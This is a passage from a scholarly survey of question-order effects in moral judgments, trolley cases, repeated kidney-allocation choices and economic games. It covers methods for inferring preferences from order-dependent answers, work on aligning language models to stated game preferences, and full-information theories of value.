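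Similarity between cases probably matters too. Disapproval of Switch rose by 36 percentage points in Göttingen, where the cases changed gradually, but by only 16 in Lanteri's experiment, where people went straight from Push to Switch. The two experiments asked different people different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A much larger experiment shows that approval does carry over, but weakly. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Each person rated Switch and either Push or *Drop* on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, a lever drops the victim into the trolley's path.

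| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People thought slightly better of pushing a man after they had judged Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues had 25 people in each order, enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so they would almost certainly have missed a shift this small. Judgments of Push therefore do change with order, but less than judgments of Switch.

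Judging the worse case first does not always make the other case seem worse. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used pairs of cases that contrast doing harm with failing to help. In one pair, a person either takes someone's life vest or fails to give up his own. Among participants who were not academics, 44% judged the two equally bad or good when taking the vest came first, and 33% when it came second. Order had the opposite effect in a similar pair about oxygen, where the figures were 21% and 37%. An explanation of order effects in trolley cases may therefore not apply to moral judgment in general.

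The trolley results are also hard to reconcile with the QQ equality, the projection model's prediction that the same proportion of people give matching answers in both orders. If nobody in Lanteri's experiment accepted pushing the man but rejected diverting the trolley, then 52% gave matching answers when Switch came first (100 minus the gap between 94 and 46) and 70% did when Push came first. For the equality to hold, at least 9% of those who saw Push first must have accepted pushing but rejected diverting. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's large experiment, only 2% rated Switch as worse than the other case.

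### Professional philosophers

Philosophers who trust their intuitions about such cases can reply that untrained people are bad at judging them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested that reply in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects about as large in professional philosophers as in other people. In a later, larger experiment, they looked for any kind of philosopher who was less affected by order. The table gives the percentage of people who rated Switch exactly the same as the other case.

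| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24 | 45 |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46 | 70 |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26 | 56 |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42 | 52 |

Order affected ethics specialists more than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be chance. Of all the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the principle usually used to explain it, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment. Neither group was detectably less affected by order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering, and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the order effect didn't shrink. A guest post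 on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), reports that later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

This is the best evidence so far that order can change the judgments of people who have already thought about a question. The midpoint of the scale means "neither good nor bad", so the average shift on Switch was from mildly good to about neutral. A philosopher's rating could shift that much while they believed throughout that diverting the trolley is permissible, so the result doesn't show that many ethicists reversed their position.

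More strikingly, the order of cases may also affect which general principles people endorse. According to the *Doctrine of the Double Effect*, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. This would explain why pushing the man is worse, since his body stops the trolley, while the person on the side track just happens to be there. At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants were asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch before Push, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases also encouraged people to judge the cases differently, 70% endorsed it.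 When both orders encouraged people to judge the cases alike, 28% did. Among those with a doctorate and expertise in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel concludes that many philosophers chose a principle afterwards to justify judgments that question order had influenced. Jeremy Pierce, a reader of his post, objected that some ethicists think we should derive principles from our judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what drives those judgments, since no philosopher would accept question order as a reason for a principle.

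The finding did not replicate. In the larger experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Only 66 of them took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. Other questions about disasters also came between the trolley cases and the principle, which may have weakened the cases' influence. For now, the evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments of cases is strong, but the evidence that it affects their principles is mixed.

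### From order effects to unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such experiments to attack *moral intuitionism*, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. An intuitionist may hold that we are entitled to believe that pushing the man is wrong simply because it strikes us as wrong and we have no reason to doubt it. Sinnott-Armstrong counts order effects as a kind of *framing effect*, along with effects of wording. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

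1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, they are not justified unless other beliefs support them.
2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. This influence is common and arises in many different situations.
4. We should be aware of how common it is.
5. In those situations, therefore, our moral intuitions are not justified unless other beliefs support them.

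The argument depends mostly on premise 2. We have no agreed list of moral truths to check an intuition against, but an inconsistency shows that there is an error somewhere. If Ana would call diverting the trolley acceptable when she reads Switch first, and wrong when she reads it second, one of those judgments must be mistaken, because the order of the questions doesn't affect whether the act is wrong.

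### How many judgments change

Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 but thinks premise 2 is too strong. Eyesight sometimes misleads us, but we are still justified in believing most of what we see. Framing undermines an intuition only if it is likely enough to have determined the answer, so Sinnott-Armstrong needs to show how often that happens.

Demaree-Cotton estimates how many people's moral judgments depend on the order of the questions by comparing groups that were asked in different orders. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), people read about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. They judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% judged the lie to a friend to be worse than the lie to a stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton infers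 that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order.

Across 30 statistically significant effects of order or wording, an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same with a different order or wording. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a clearly excessive risk of error was 45%. Demaree-Cotton therefore concludes that he has not shown the risk to be too high, though she admits that she has only a weak sense of how much risk is too much.

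Her method counts only net movement, so switches in opposite directions cancel out. The true share of changeable judgments could be much higher than 20%, and finding it would require asking the same people more than once.

Two other features of the method make intuitions look worse than they are. She averages only the significant results, leaving out cases where order made no detectable difference. And someone whose answer depends on order is wrong in one order but right in the other. If 20% of people are like this and both orders are equally common, order causes errors in only 10% of judgments. (The stable judgments may still be wrong for other reasons.)

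Demaree-Cotton also considers several influences acting at once, as they may in ordinary life. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Nobody had studied such combinations, so it is unclear whether the influences would combine in this way.

Her strongest point is that experimenters use trolley cases because people find them hard, and that most people have no stake in the answer. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau replied to Sinnott-Armstrong that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child deliberately. He is surely right about that example, but order also affects answers to survey questions about abortion, so it doesn't matter only for far-fetched cases.

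### Learning from the first case

Sometimes it is reasonable for one case to change a judgment about another, just as a juror who hears a second witness should revise her opinion of the first. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the objection to trusting intuitions relies on an ambiguous principle. On one reading, the experiments support the claim that people's judgments are sensitive to order, but the principle that such judgments are unreliable is false. On the other, the experiments give only weak support, and the principle would also imply that careful reasoning, testimony, memory and perception are unreliable, because they are sensitive to order in the same way.

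Order effects can arise through *updating*, when considering one case changes a person's opinion about another. Suppose Ben reads Switch first and approves of diverting the trolley, then reads Push and realises how much he objects to using someone as a tool. If he could return to Switch, he might now disapprove. Carla reads Push first and disapproves of both. Their recorded answers to Switch differ only because Ben gave his before he had thought about Push, and both could end up with the same opinion. Updating need not be a fault. *Ordering* would be more troubling, because Ben and Carla would still disagree after considering both cases, solely because they had read them in different orders.

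Most of the trolley experiments can't separate these possibilities, because participants rate each case once, as they come to it. Asking everyone to rate both cases again at the end could separate them. The 2012 question about double effect comes closer to doing so, because every philosopher had seen all the cases before answering it. The gap between 70% and 28% is therefore evidence of a true ordering effect, but this kind of finding failed to replicate.

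Order effects are harder to defend as updating in the philosophers than in other people. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for ten years learns nothing new when she sees Push. The case may remind her of a consideration she had neglected, but if she needs the reminder, her judgment still depends on what happens to be on her mind.

### The same choice on different days

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly gave the same people the same moral choices. They were following up a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues, which measured the stability of such choices in fewer than 50 participants.

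Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the choices, the order of the facts, and which patient was on the left to make repeated choices harder to recognise. They analysed the 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who started.

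When participants faced the same choice repeatedly, they picked the patient they chose less often between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced.

The upper figure, 20%, is larger than it sounds. Someone who picks Patient A in eight of ten showings and Patient B in two has a rate of 20%, but her answers differ in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of showings, or 36%. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average a rate of about 38% over ten showings, rather than 50%, because the rate counts only the less common answer. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing.

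### Noise, order and changed minds

Three things could produce these reversals. One is noise, as when a tired participant misreads a number. Another is an order effect, as when seeing a pair of heavy drinkers makes the next patient, a moderate drinker, look responsible. The third is a considered change of mind, as when a participant decides after further thought that past crimes shouldn't count.

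A participant who changes her mind can get the same consistency score as one whose answers vary without a pattern. Suppose one participant picks Patient A in the first six showings and Patient B in the last four, while another picks A six times and B four times in no particular sequence. Both score 60%, but only the first looks like someone who has changed her mind. Shuffling the choices stops order from favouring either patient on average, but each showing still follows different choices, so order effects look like noise. An analyst could look for these effects by checking whether the preceding choice predicts the answer.

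Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are not just random noise, because people reversed themselves more often when they found a choice difficult, considered more facts, or deliberated longer. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person with fixed values who makes small random errors would also reverse herself most often on hard choices. When two patients' claims seem nearly equal to her, a small error is enough to change her choice.

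Their better evidence of real change comes from comparing sessions over time. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact. The further apart in time two sessions were, the less similar their models were. The correlation between time gap and similarity was only −0.12, but noise that stayed constant would produce no trend.

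The reasons for change also differed between people. A group of 147 people had stable answers and stable models, and relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and taken a shortcut. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures and kept using many facts. They may have had no settled view, or wanted to judge each case on its merits.

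### Training an AI system on one set of answers

Researchers who build AI systems to reflect people's moral preferences usually collect those preferences once. To see how unstable preferences affect such systems, Keswani and colleagues trained several models to predict participants' choices. Models fitted to one person at a time had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's choices together.

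Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone picks Patient A 80% of the time with no pattern, even the best possible prediction will be wrong one time in five, so those errors don't show that the system modeled her values incorrectly. The results for the least stable group are more worrying because, in three of the four sessions used for training, errors grew as more time passed after training.

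Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should adapt when people's answers change because they have learned or reflected, and ignore changes due to fatigue or distraction. A record of choices can't show which of these happened, so they suggest also asking people for their reasons and pointing out their inconsistencies to them. This would help identify considered changes, but each request for a reason is another elicitation. If people who have just rejected Push carry a rule over to Switch, participants who have just explained one kidney decision may carry their explanation over to the next.

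## Inferring what people value when their answers depend on order

A researcher may have to report how many people prefer cooperating to defecting when people's answers depend on the order of the questions. In the worked example of indeterminate types, 50% of players cooperate when the Prisoner's Dilemma comes first, and 72% do when it follows an Ultimatum Game. Economists have proposed several rules for such cases, which can lead to quite different conclusions from the same two percentages.

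### Ranking only what no order reverses

The most cautious rule comes from Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. A person *unambiguously chooses* one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available. A planner, the economists' term for someone who has to decide on her behalf, should follow her choices where they agree and accept having no guidance where they conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking is never circular, and that any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

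A player who cooperates in both orders ranks cooperation above defection, and one who defects in both ranks it below. For a player who switches, the rule gives no ranking at all. The two percentages don't settle how many players switch, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Both of these populations produce 50% and 72%:

| | Order moves people one way only | Order moves as many people as possible |
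|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both orders | 50% | 22% |
| Cooperate only after the Ultimatum Game | 22% | 50% |
| Cooperate only when the dilemma comes first | 0% | 28% |
| Defect in both orders | 28% | 0% |

The rule therefore leaves between 22% and 78% of players without a ranking, and the researcher can't determine the exact share unless she sees the same people play in both orders. This is hard because playing in one order may affect how people play in the other.

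The rule is more informative when there are more options. It doesn't rank Greek against Indian for the diner who first picked Indian food, and then Greek once a pizzeria joined the list. But she never picked Thai or pizza when Greek or Indian was available, so if she made no other choices, a friend booking a table knows to avoid the Thai restaurant and the pizzeria.

Prices work similarly. Students in Ariely and colleagues' experiment asked for an average of $5.56 to listen to the 300-second tone in one order and $3.65 in the other. If one student would give both answers, depending on the order, she unambiguously accepts the tone for anything above $5.56 and refuses it for anything below $3.65. The rule gives no ranking for offers in between.

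All this depends on what counts as the same choice. Bernheim and Rangel call a feature an *ancillary condition* if it may affect what someone chooses but a planner should ignore it when describing the options. To identify such features, they suggest asking what would change if the planner made the decision instead. A car's colour is the same whoever picks the car, so it is part of the option. The time at which the person chooses does not carry over to a planner's decision, so they treat it as ancillary.

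An earlier ultimatum offer is harder to classify. If it only made the player think about trust, it is an ancillary condition and her choices conflict. But if she cares about her own conduct, as Sen's party guest did, a generous offer remains part of that conduct even when a planner makes her next decision. Defecting after such an offer could then count as a different option, in which case she has not reversed any choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places, and they consider it an advantage of their approach that it shows where analysts disagree.

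They also allow a planner to discard some choices, for example because the situation confused or manipulated the person. This can make the ranking complete, but the result depends on which choices she discards, and she can't determine that from the choices themselves. If she ignores every choice made after an Ultimatum Game, 50% of players prefer to cooperate, compared with 72% if she ignores every choice made before one.

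### Relying on consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, draw stronger conclusions from the same kind of data, without seeing anyone choose twice. Applied to order, their method makes four assumptions:

- Order affects what people choose but not what they prefer.
- The researcher assigns people to the two orders at random, or in some other way unrelated to how they would choose.
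- Anyone who would choose the same option in both orders prefers that option.
- Order moves choices in one direction only.

Under the last assumption, an Ultimatum Game may turn a defector into a cooperator but never the reverse. Anyone who cooperates when the dilemma comes first would therefore also cooperate after an Ultimatum Game, which makes 50% of players consistent cooperators. Anyone who defects after an Ultimatum Game would also defect without one, which makes 28% consistent defectors. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer to cooperate is

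50 / (50 + 28) = 64%.

The other 22% do whatever the order favours, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The share of the population that prefers cooperation is therefore somewhere between 50%, if all of them prefer to defect, and 72%, if all of them prefer to cooperate.

Without the assumption about direction, the results are much weaker. At least 64% of consistent choosers still prefer to cooperate, but the share in the whole population could be anything from 22% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people may prefer an option that only a minority chooses in each order. Suppose 40% of players cooperate only when the dilemma comes first, 45% cooperate only when it comes second, and 15% never cooperate. Most players defect in both orders, yet up to 85% could prefer to cooperate.

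The assumption about direction also fails if people choose partly at random. Suppose every player has a 50% chance of cooperating in one order and, independently, a 72% chance in the other. Then 36% would cooperate both times and 14% would defect both times, so 72% of the consistent players would be cooperators, not 64%. More importantly, none of the players would have a settled preference. The original example is similar, because every player starts in the same undecided state. Goldin and Reck's formula would estimate the preferences of committed cooperators and defectors when there are none.

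### Beliefs and repeated mistakes

The assumption that order doesn't change preferences is especially doubtful in games. Goldin and Reck note that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes which one she wants. A player's beliefs about her partner may similarly change which option she wants. If playing the Ultimatum Game only makes her more hopeful about strangers, she may switch to cooperating without any change in what she values, yet the method counts her as someone whose choices don't reveal her preference.

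Beliefs also affect how we should interpret the consistent choosers. Some of the 50% who always cooperate might defect if they thought worse of strangers. The 64% therefore measures what people prefer to do given what they currently expect of others, not how much they value cooperation. Changes in belief also cause a problem for Bernheim and Rangel's rule. In their framework, the objective information available to a person helps define her options, so a player who has seen her partner's last move faces a new choice. But if a player gets no feedback and switches only because she has become more hopeful about strangers, she has no new information, so the rule treats her choices as conflicting.

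People who choose consistently can also be mistaken. A player who misreads the payoff table and thinks cooperating earns her more will cooperate in both orders, and the method will treat her choice as a genuine preference for cooperation. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can correct only for mistakes that vary with the feature under study.

### What order-sensitive people want

To narrow the range between 50% and 72%, a researcher needs to know something about the 22% whose answers depend on order. If sensitivity to order were unrelated to preferences, she could assume that 64% of them prefer to cooperate, the same share as among people who choose consistently. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to be wrong in many cases. For example, people may think harder when more is at stake for them. If cooperators care more about the outcome than defectors do, a larger share of them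 will choose consistently, and 64% will be too high an estimate for the whole population.

One solution is to compare similar people. In this invented example, half the players have been in many experiments and half are newcomers.

| | Cooperate, dilemma first | Cooperate, dilemma second | Share of consistent choosers who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced players | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Newcomers | 60% | 94% | 91% |
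| Everyone | 50% | 72% | 64% |

Order affects 34% of newcomers but only 10% of experienced players, so newcomers are underrepresented among consistent choosers. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the estimate for the whole population from 64% to about 68%. This assumes that, within each group, order-sensitive people want the same things as everyone else.

Another solution is to make some people more sensitive to order on purpose, for instance by having them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Suppose that 45% of these distracted players cooperate when the dilemma comes first and 80% when it comes second. Consistent cooperators have fallen from 50% to 45%, and consistent defectors from 28% to 20%. Distraction has therefore made another 13% of players sensitive to order, and 5 in 13 of them, or 38%, prefer to cooperate. If the same share of the 22% who were already sensitive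 to order prefer to cooperate, about 58% of the population would prefer cooperation. That assumption could easily be wrong, because people who switch only when distracted may differ from people who switch without distraction. The method also requires that memorising a number doesn't change what players want or expect of each other.

Goldin and Reck tried their methods on a pension plan that some employees had to opt into and others had to opt out of. They found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol. They still concluded that, under plausible assumptions, most employees wanted to be in the plan.

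### Modelling the distortion

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant proposed a different approach in 2012. As Goldin and Reck describe it, the researcher assumes that each person has a stable ranking of the options and specifies exactly how the situation turns that ranking into a choice. The researcher can then infer people's preferences from their choices.

In the running example, suppose that making an offer puts some natural defectors in a generous mood for a few minutes. Then players choose what they really prefer when the dilemma comes first, so 50% prefer to cooperate. Suppose instead that some natural cooperators are wary at the start and relax only after playing a game. Then players choose what they really prefer when the dilemma comes second, so 72% prefer to cooperate. Both models fit the two percentages perfectly.

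Goldin and Reck make the same criticism more generally, arguing that the conclusion often depends on which model the researcher picks, and that choices alone may not show which model is right. Further experiments would help here. If the offer creates a passing mood, a half-hour break between the games should bring cooperation back towards 50%. If the first game helps players relax, half an hour of solitary work before the dilemma might also relax them and raise cooperation without any offer. A model is most useful when it makes predictions like these. Without evidence from such tests, its conclusions mostly reflect the researcher's assumptions.

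### Is there a rational agent inside?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to this way of thinking. They argued that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences who is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their view, economists try to remove the shell's distortions to find out what the inner agent wants, but have not shown that such an agent exists.

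A player might cooperate only after an Ultimatum Game. Even if she had perfect attention and memory and understood the payoffs, she couldn't work out from logic alone how much to care about a stranger. She might feel warmer towards strangers after making an offer than before, and neither feeling would be a mistake. She would then have no true preference that the order of the games could distort. The same could easily be true of people who construct their preferences as they answer.

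The objection is strongest against models that assume a stable ranking from the start. It also applies to Goldin and Reck, who assume that even the 22% who choose inconsistently prefer one option. But a researcher who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences worth respecting can report only the 64% figure for consistent choosers. She then doesn't have to assume an inner agent for the 22%, though her result doesn't cover them.

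Bernheim and Rangel had already answered a version of the objection. They think a planner should respect choices because they are choices, not because they are evidence of hidden objectives, and they treat preferences only as a convenient way to summarise choices. Bernheim makes the same case in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, where he argues that the approach has the merit of needing no unverifiable assumptions about what lies behind a choice.

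This reply works for their basic rule but less well once a planner starts discarding choices. To judge that a player was confused in an Ultimatum Game, the planner seems to need some idea of what the player would have done with a clear head. She can avoid this by discarding only choices based on a factual mistake, such as those of players who fail a quiz on the payoff table. But most of the order effects in games, surveys and moral judgment involve no obvious factual mistake, so she would have to leave them unresolved.

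### Designing the questions differently

Researchers can also try to prevent order effects or make them easier to interpret, but each of the usual remedies deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing (assigning orders at random) | Bias from always using one order | Each person's own order effect |
| Using first answers only | The influence of earlier questions in the study | The influence of instructions and of whatever happened before the study |
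| Spacing questions apart | Passing moods and thoughts | Remembered answers, and rules people have adopted |
| Showing all questions before any is answered | Differences in what people know when they answer | The influence of the questions on each other |
| Letting people revise | Answers people gave before they had thought of something relevant | The wish to look consistent, and attachment to a first answer |

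**Counterbalancing** is essential for measuring order effects, but many researchers also use it to average them out. In the running example, the average over both orders is 61%. That average doesn't match the result from either order, and it depends on how many people the researcher assigns to each. If three quarters of the participants play the dilemma first, it drops to 55.5%.

The average may not describe any individual either. A proposer who offers one unit in one order and six in the other has an average offer of 3.5, which she never made and which the simplified Ultimatum Game doesn't allow. Similarly, the average cooperation rate could be 61% because 61% of people always cooperate and the rest never do, or because 78% of people switch with the order, as in the earlier table.

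Averaging also pulls results towards 50%, because it counts each order-sensitive person as half a supporter. Goldin and Reck observe that this could change the result of a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the vote, and 54% of voters support it whatever the wording, 26% always oppose it, and 20% follow the wording. If officials randomly give half the voters each wording, 64% vote yes and the proposal fails, even though 67.5% of the voters who aren't affected by the wording support it.

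Using only each person's first answer avoids the problem of averaging, but it discards half the data when there are two questions and seventeen eighteenths when there are eighteen. The researcher also can't study how one person's answers fit together. And a first answer isn't necessarily truer than a later one, since in the model of wary players the second answer shows what people want.

**Spacing** should help most when an earlier question has left something on people's minds, as in Deaton's study, where one question in between removed most of the effect. Kopsacheilis and Goerg suggest treating their order effects as an upper limit, because they asked for each self-rating right next to the matching task, whereas the survey they adapted keeps the self-ratings and tasks in separate blocks. Spacing helps less when people treat an earlier answer as a precedent. In Ariely and colleagues' study,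 students were still influenced by their first price two noises later. A long gap also gives people time to change for unrelated reasons.

**Showing all the questions first** would have helped in the baseball poll, by telling everyone about both scandals before they answered. But it can also change what people think the questions mean, as seems to have happened when German interviewers announced the relationship and life-satisfaction questions as a pair. People also have to read the list in some order, so order may still affect their answers.

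Letting people revise their answers would help someone like Ben in the trolley example, who thought of an objection only after he had answered. But people may also revise just to make their answers match, and the order of the questions could determine which answer they change. Kopsacheilis and Goerg's participants saw one question at a time and couldn't go back, so we can't tell from their results how much of an order effect would remain if people could revise. Revising on one day also wouldn't guarantee the same answer on another, as the repeated kidney choices showed.

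A researcher can combine several of these. She could randomise the order, let people revise their answers at the end, and report first and final answers separately for each order. Readers could then see the 50% and the 72%, and whether revision brought the two figures closer together.

### Estimating preferences from eighteen games

Some economists try to measure what people value from many games at once. Van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 people at Tilburg University play six versions each of a *sequential* Prisoner's Dilemma (in which one player moves first and the other responds), a trust game and an Ultimatum Game. Everyone chose a move for both roles and then said what they thought others would do. The researchers assumed that each person weighs up four things:

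- her own expected payoff, given what she believes about others
- her dislike of getting less than the other player (α, often called *envy*)
- her dislike of getting more (β, or *guilt*)
- the payoff she would get if the other player used the same strategy as she does (κ, or *Kantian morality*, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea that we should act as we would want everyone to act).

In one trust game, both players get 30 points if the first doesn't invest. If she invests and the second player gives some back, both get 70. If he keeps everything, she gets 20 and he gets 80. Suppose a player with no envy or guilt is sure that others never invest and never give anything back. If she cares only about points, she won't invest. But if both players invested and gave back, each would get 70 in either role. Giving that thought a weight κ and her actual prospects a weight 1 − κ, she compares

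Investing and giving back yields (1 − κ) × (20 + 30) + κ × (70 + 70), and not investing yields 30 + 30.

(Each pair of numbers covers the two roles, which are equally likely.) She invests if κ is greater than one ninth.

People don't always choose what such a formula recommends, so the researchers added random noise to it and chose the values of α, β and κ that made the observed choices most likely. With one set of values for everyone, they estimated 0.15 for envy, 0.03 for guilt and 0.19 for Kantian morality. The guilt estimate is another average that describes almost nobody. When the researchers allowed for two types of people, 63% disliked being ahead (β = 0.13) and 37% liked it (β = −0.34).

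This design handles beliefs better than Goldin and Reck's method, since a player who cooperates more because she has become more optimistic won't necessarily appear to have changed her preferences. It handles order less well. The researchers drew the order of the games at random for each of eight sessions. If everyone in a session had the same order, the experiment covered only eight of the 6.4 quadrillion possible orders. Randomizing the order keeps one game from always coming first, but it doesn't show how much earlier games affected anyone's later choices.

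The method also assumes that a person's α, β and κ stay the same through a session of about an hour, and that the noise in one choice is independent of the noise in the next. A carry-over effect would violate this. If an early game put someone in a generous mood for the next five, the estimates of her lasting preferences would partly reflect that mood. People who like their answers to match could also look more Kantian than they are. In this model, a Kantian differs from other people because her move in one role depends on what she would do in the other. Someone who cooperates in both roles just to be consistent shows the same link. Asking about the two roles on different days would help separate these explanations.

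The researchers left 27 of the 136 people out of their main analysis because the estimates for them were so extreme, though they report similar but noisier results for the full group. Some of the 27 may have had unusual but stable values, while others may have had no single set of values that fitted all eighteen games. Comparing the orders in which they played the games could help distinguish these cases.

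The published version of *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) again found two or three types of people, all with some Kantian concern. The estimates for the average person changed considerably, to 0.24 for guilt (β) and 0.10 for Kantian morality (κ). Different assumptions about risk may explain part of the change. In the 2019 draft, assuming that people were indifferent to risk lowered the estimate of κ for 80 of the 109 people in the main analysis, and made β positive for most of them. A researcher's conclusions about people's values can therefore depend heavily on her model, even before she considers the order of the questions.

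### Using the games to train language models

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave the same eighteen games to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. It cooperated as first mover in 97% of the sequential dilemmas, compared with 30% for the human participants, and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Fitting the same formula to its choices gave 0.61 for guilt, compared with 0.24 for the humans, and only 0.05 for Kantian morality.

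The researchers then trained two versions of the model to follow explicit preferences, and used the human estimates only as a benchmark. One version was meant to maximise its own payoff, and the other to give equal weight to its own payoff and to Kantian morality (κ = 0.5). For each version, the researchers generated 400 sequential dilemmas and calculated the best move under that version's formula.

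Human behaviour entered these calculations as beliefs. The researchers assumed that 33% of opponents cooperate as first movers, 28% return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection, the average rates among the human participants. In one training example, mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and a lone cooperator gets 34 while the defector gets 90. A selfish first mover can expect

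0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating, and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting.

So the correct answer in the training data is to cooperate. If fewer than about 21% of people returned cooperation, and nothing else changed, the correct answer would be to defect. An order effect of eight percentage points in the human data could therefore reverse what the model learns in this case, even though the researchers chose its preferences.

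After training, the selfish version never returned cooperation. The moral version usually did, but less often when the payoffs gave a Kantian less reason to. The estimates generally moved only part of the way towards their targets. For the moral version, κ rose to 0.41, but the guilt estimate was still 0.44, when its target was zero. For the selfish version, κ moved away from its target of zero, to 0.17.

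Order couldn't have affected the models' answers in these tests, because each game was a separate conversation and the model had no memory of the others. The estimates are therefore cleaner than the human ones, but they don't show how the models would behave if they played several games in one conversation, where earlier choices remain in the model's input. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose using such games to certify AI systems before deployment, and would test whether a system makes the same choice when the description changes but the payoffs don't. An evaluator could also test for order effects by running the eighteen games in a single conversation, repeating this in many random orders, and comparing the results with those from separate conversations.

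## Order and the theory that value is what an informed person would want

Economists who infer preferences from order-dependent answers start from choices people actually made. Some philosophers instead hold a *full-information theory*, according to which something is good for a person if she would want it once she knew all the relevant facts and was thinking clearly.

Richard Brandt proposed an influential version of this theory in 1979. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt defined "good" as what a person would desire after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect her desires, drawing on the accepted science of her day, publicly available evidence and the rules of logic. A smoker, for example, would dwell on lung disease until the thought no longer changed his craving,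 without anyone telling him what he ought to want.

Peter Railton's version of the theory allows that a map can be good for a person who is lost, even though someone who knew everything would have no use for one. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, explains that Railton imagines an idealized version of the person, who reasons perfectly and knows all about the world, her own psychology and every course open to her. The person's good is what this idealized self would want her actual self to want, which may include a map. David Lewis proposed a similar theory of values in general in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He defined our values as exactly the things we would tend to value in ideal conditions.

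Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes part of these theories' appeal. If a person's good depends on something in herself, it's easy to see why she cares about it. The theories also allow her to be wrong about her good, because she may lack information.

The theory that value is what an informed person would want also seems to deal with order effects, because it excludes hasty and mistaken answers. An informed player would not misread the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an informed person judging Pete Rose would already know about both baseball scandals.

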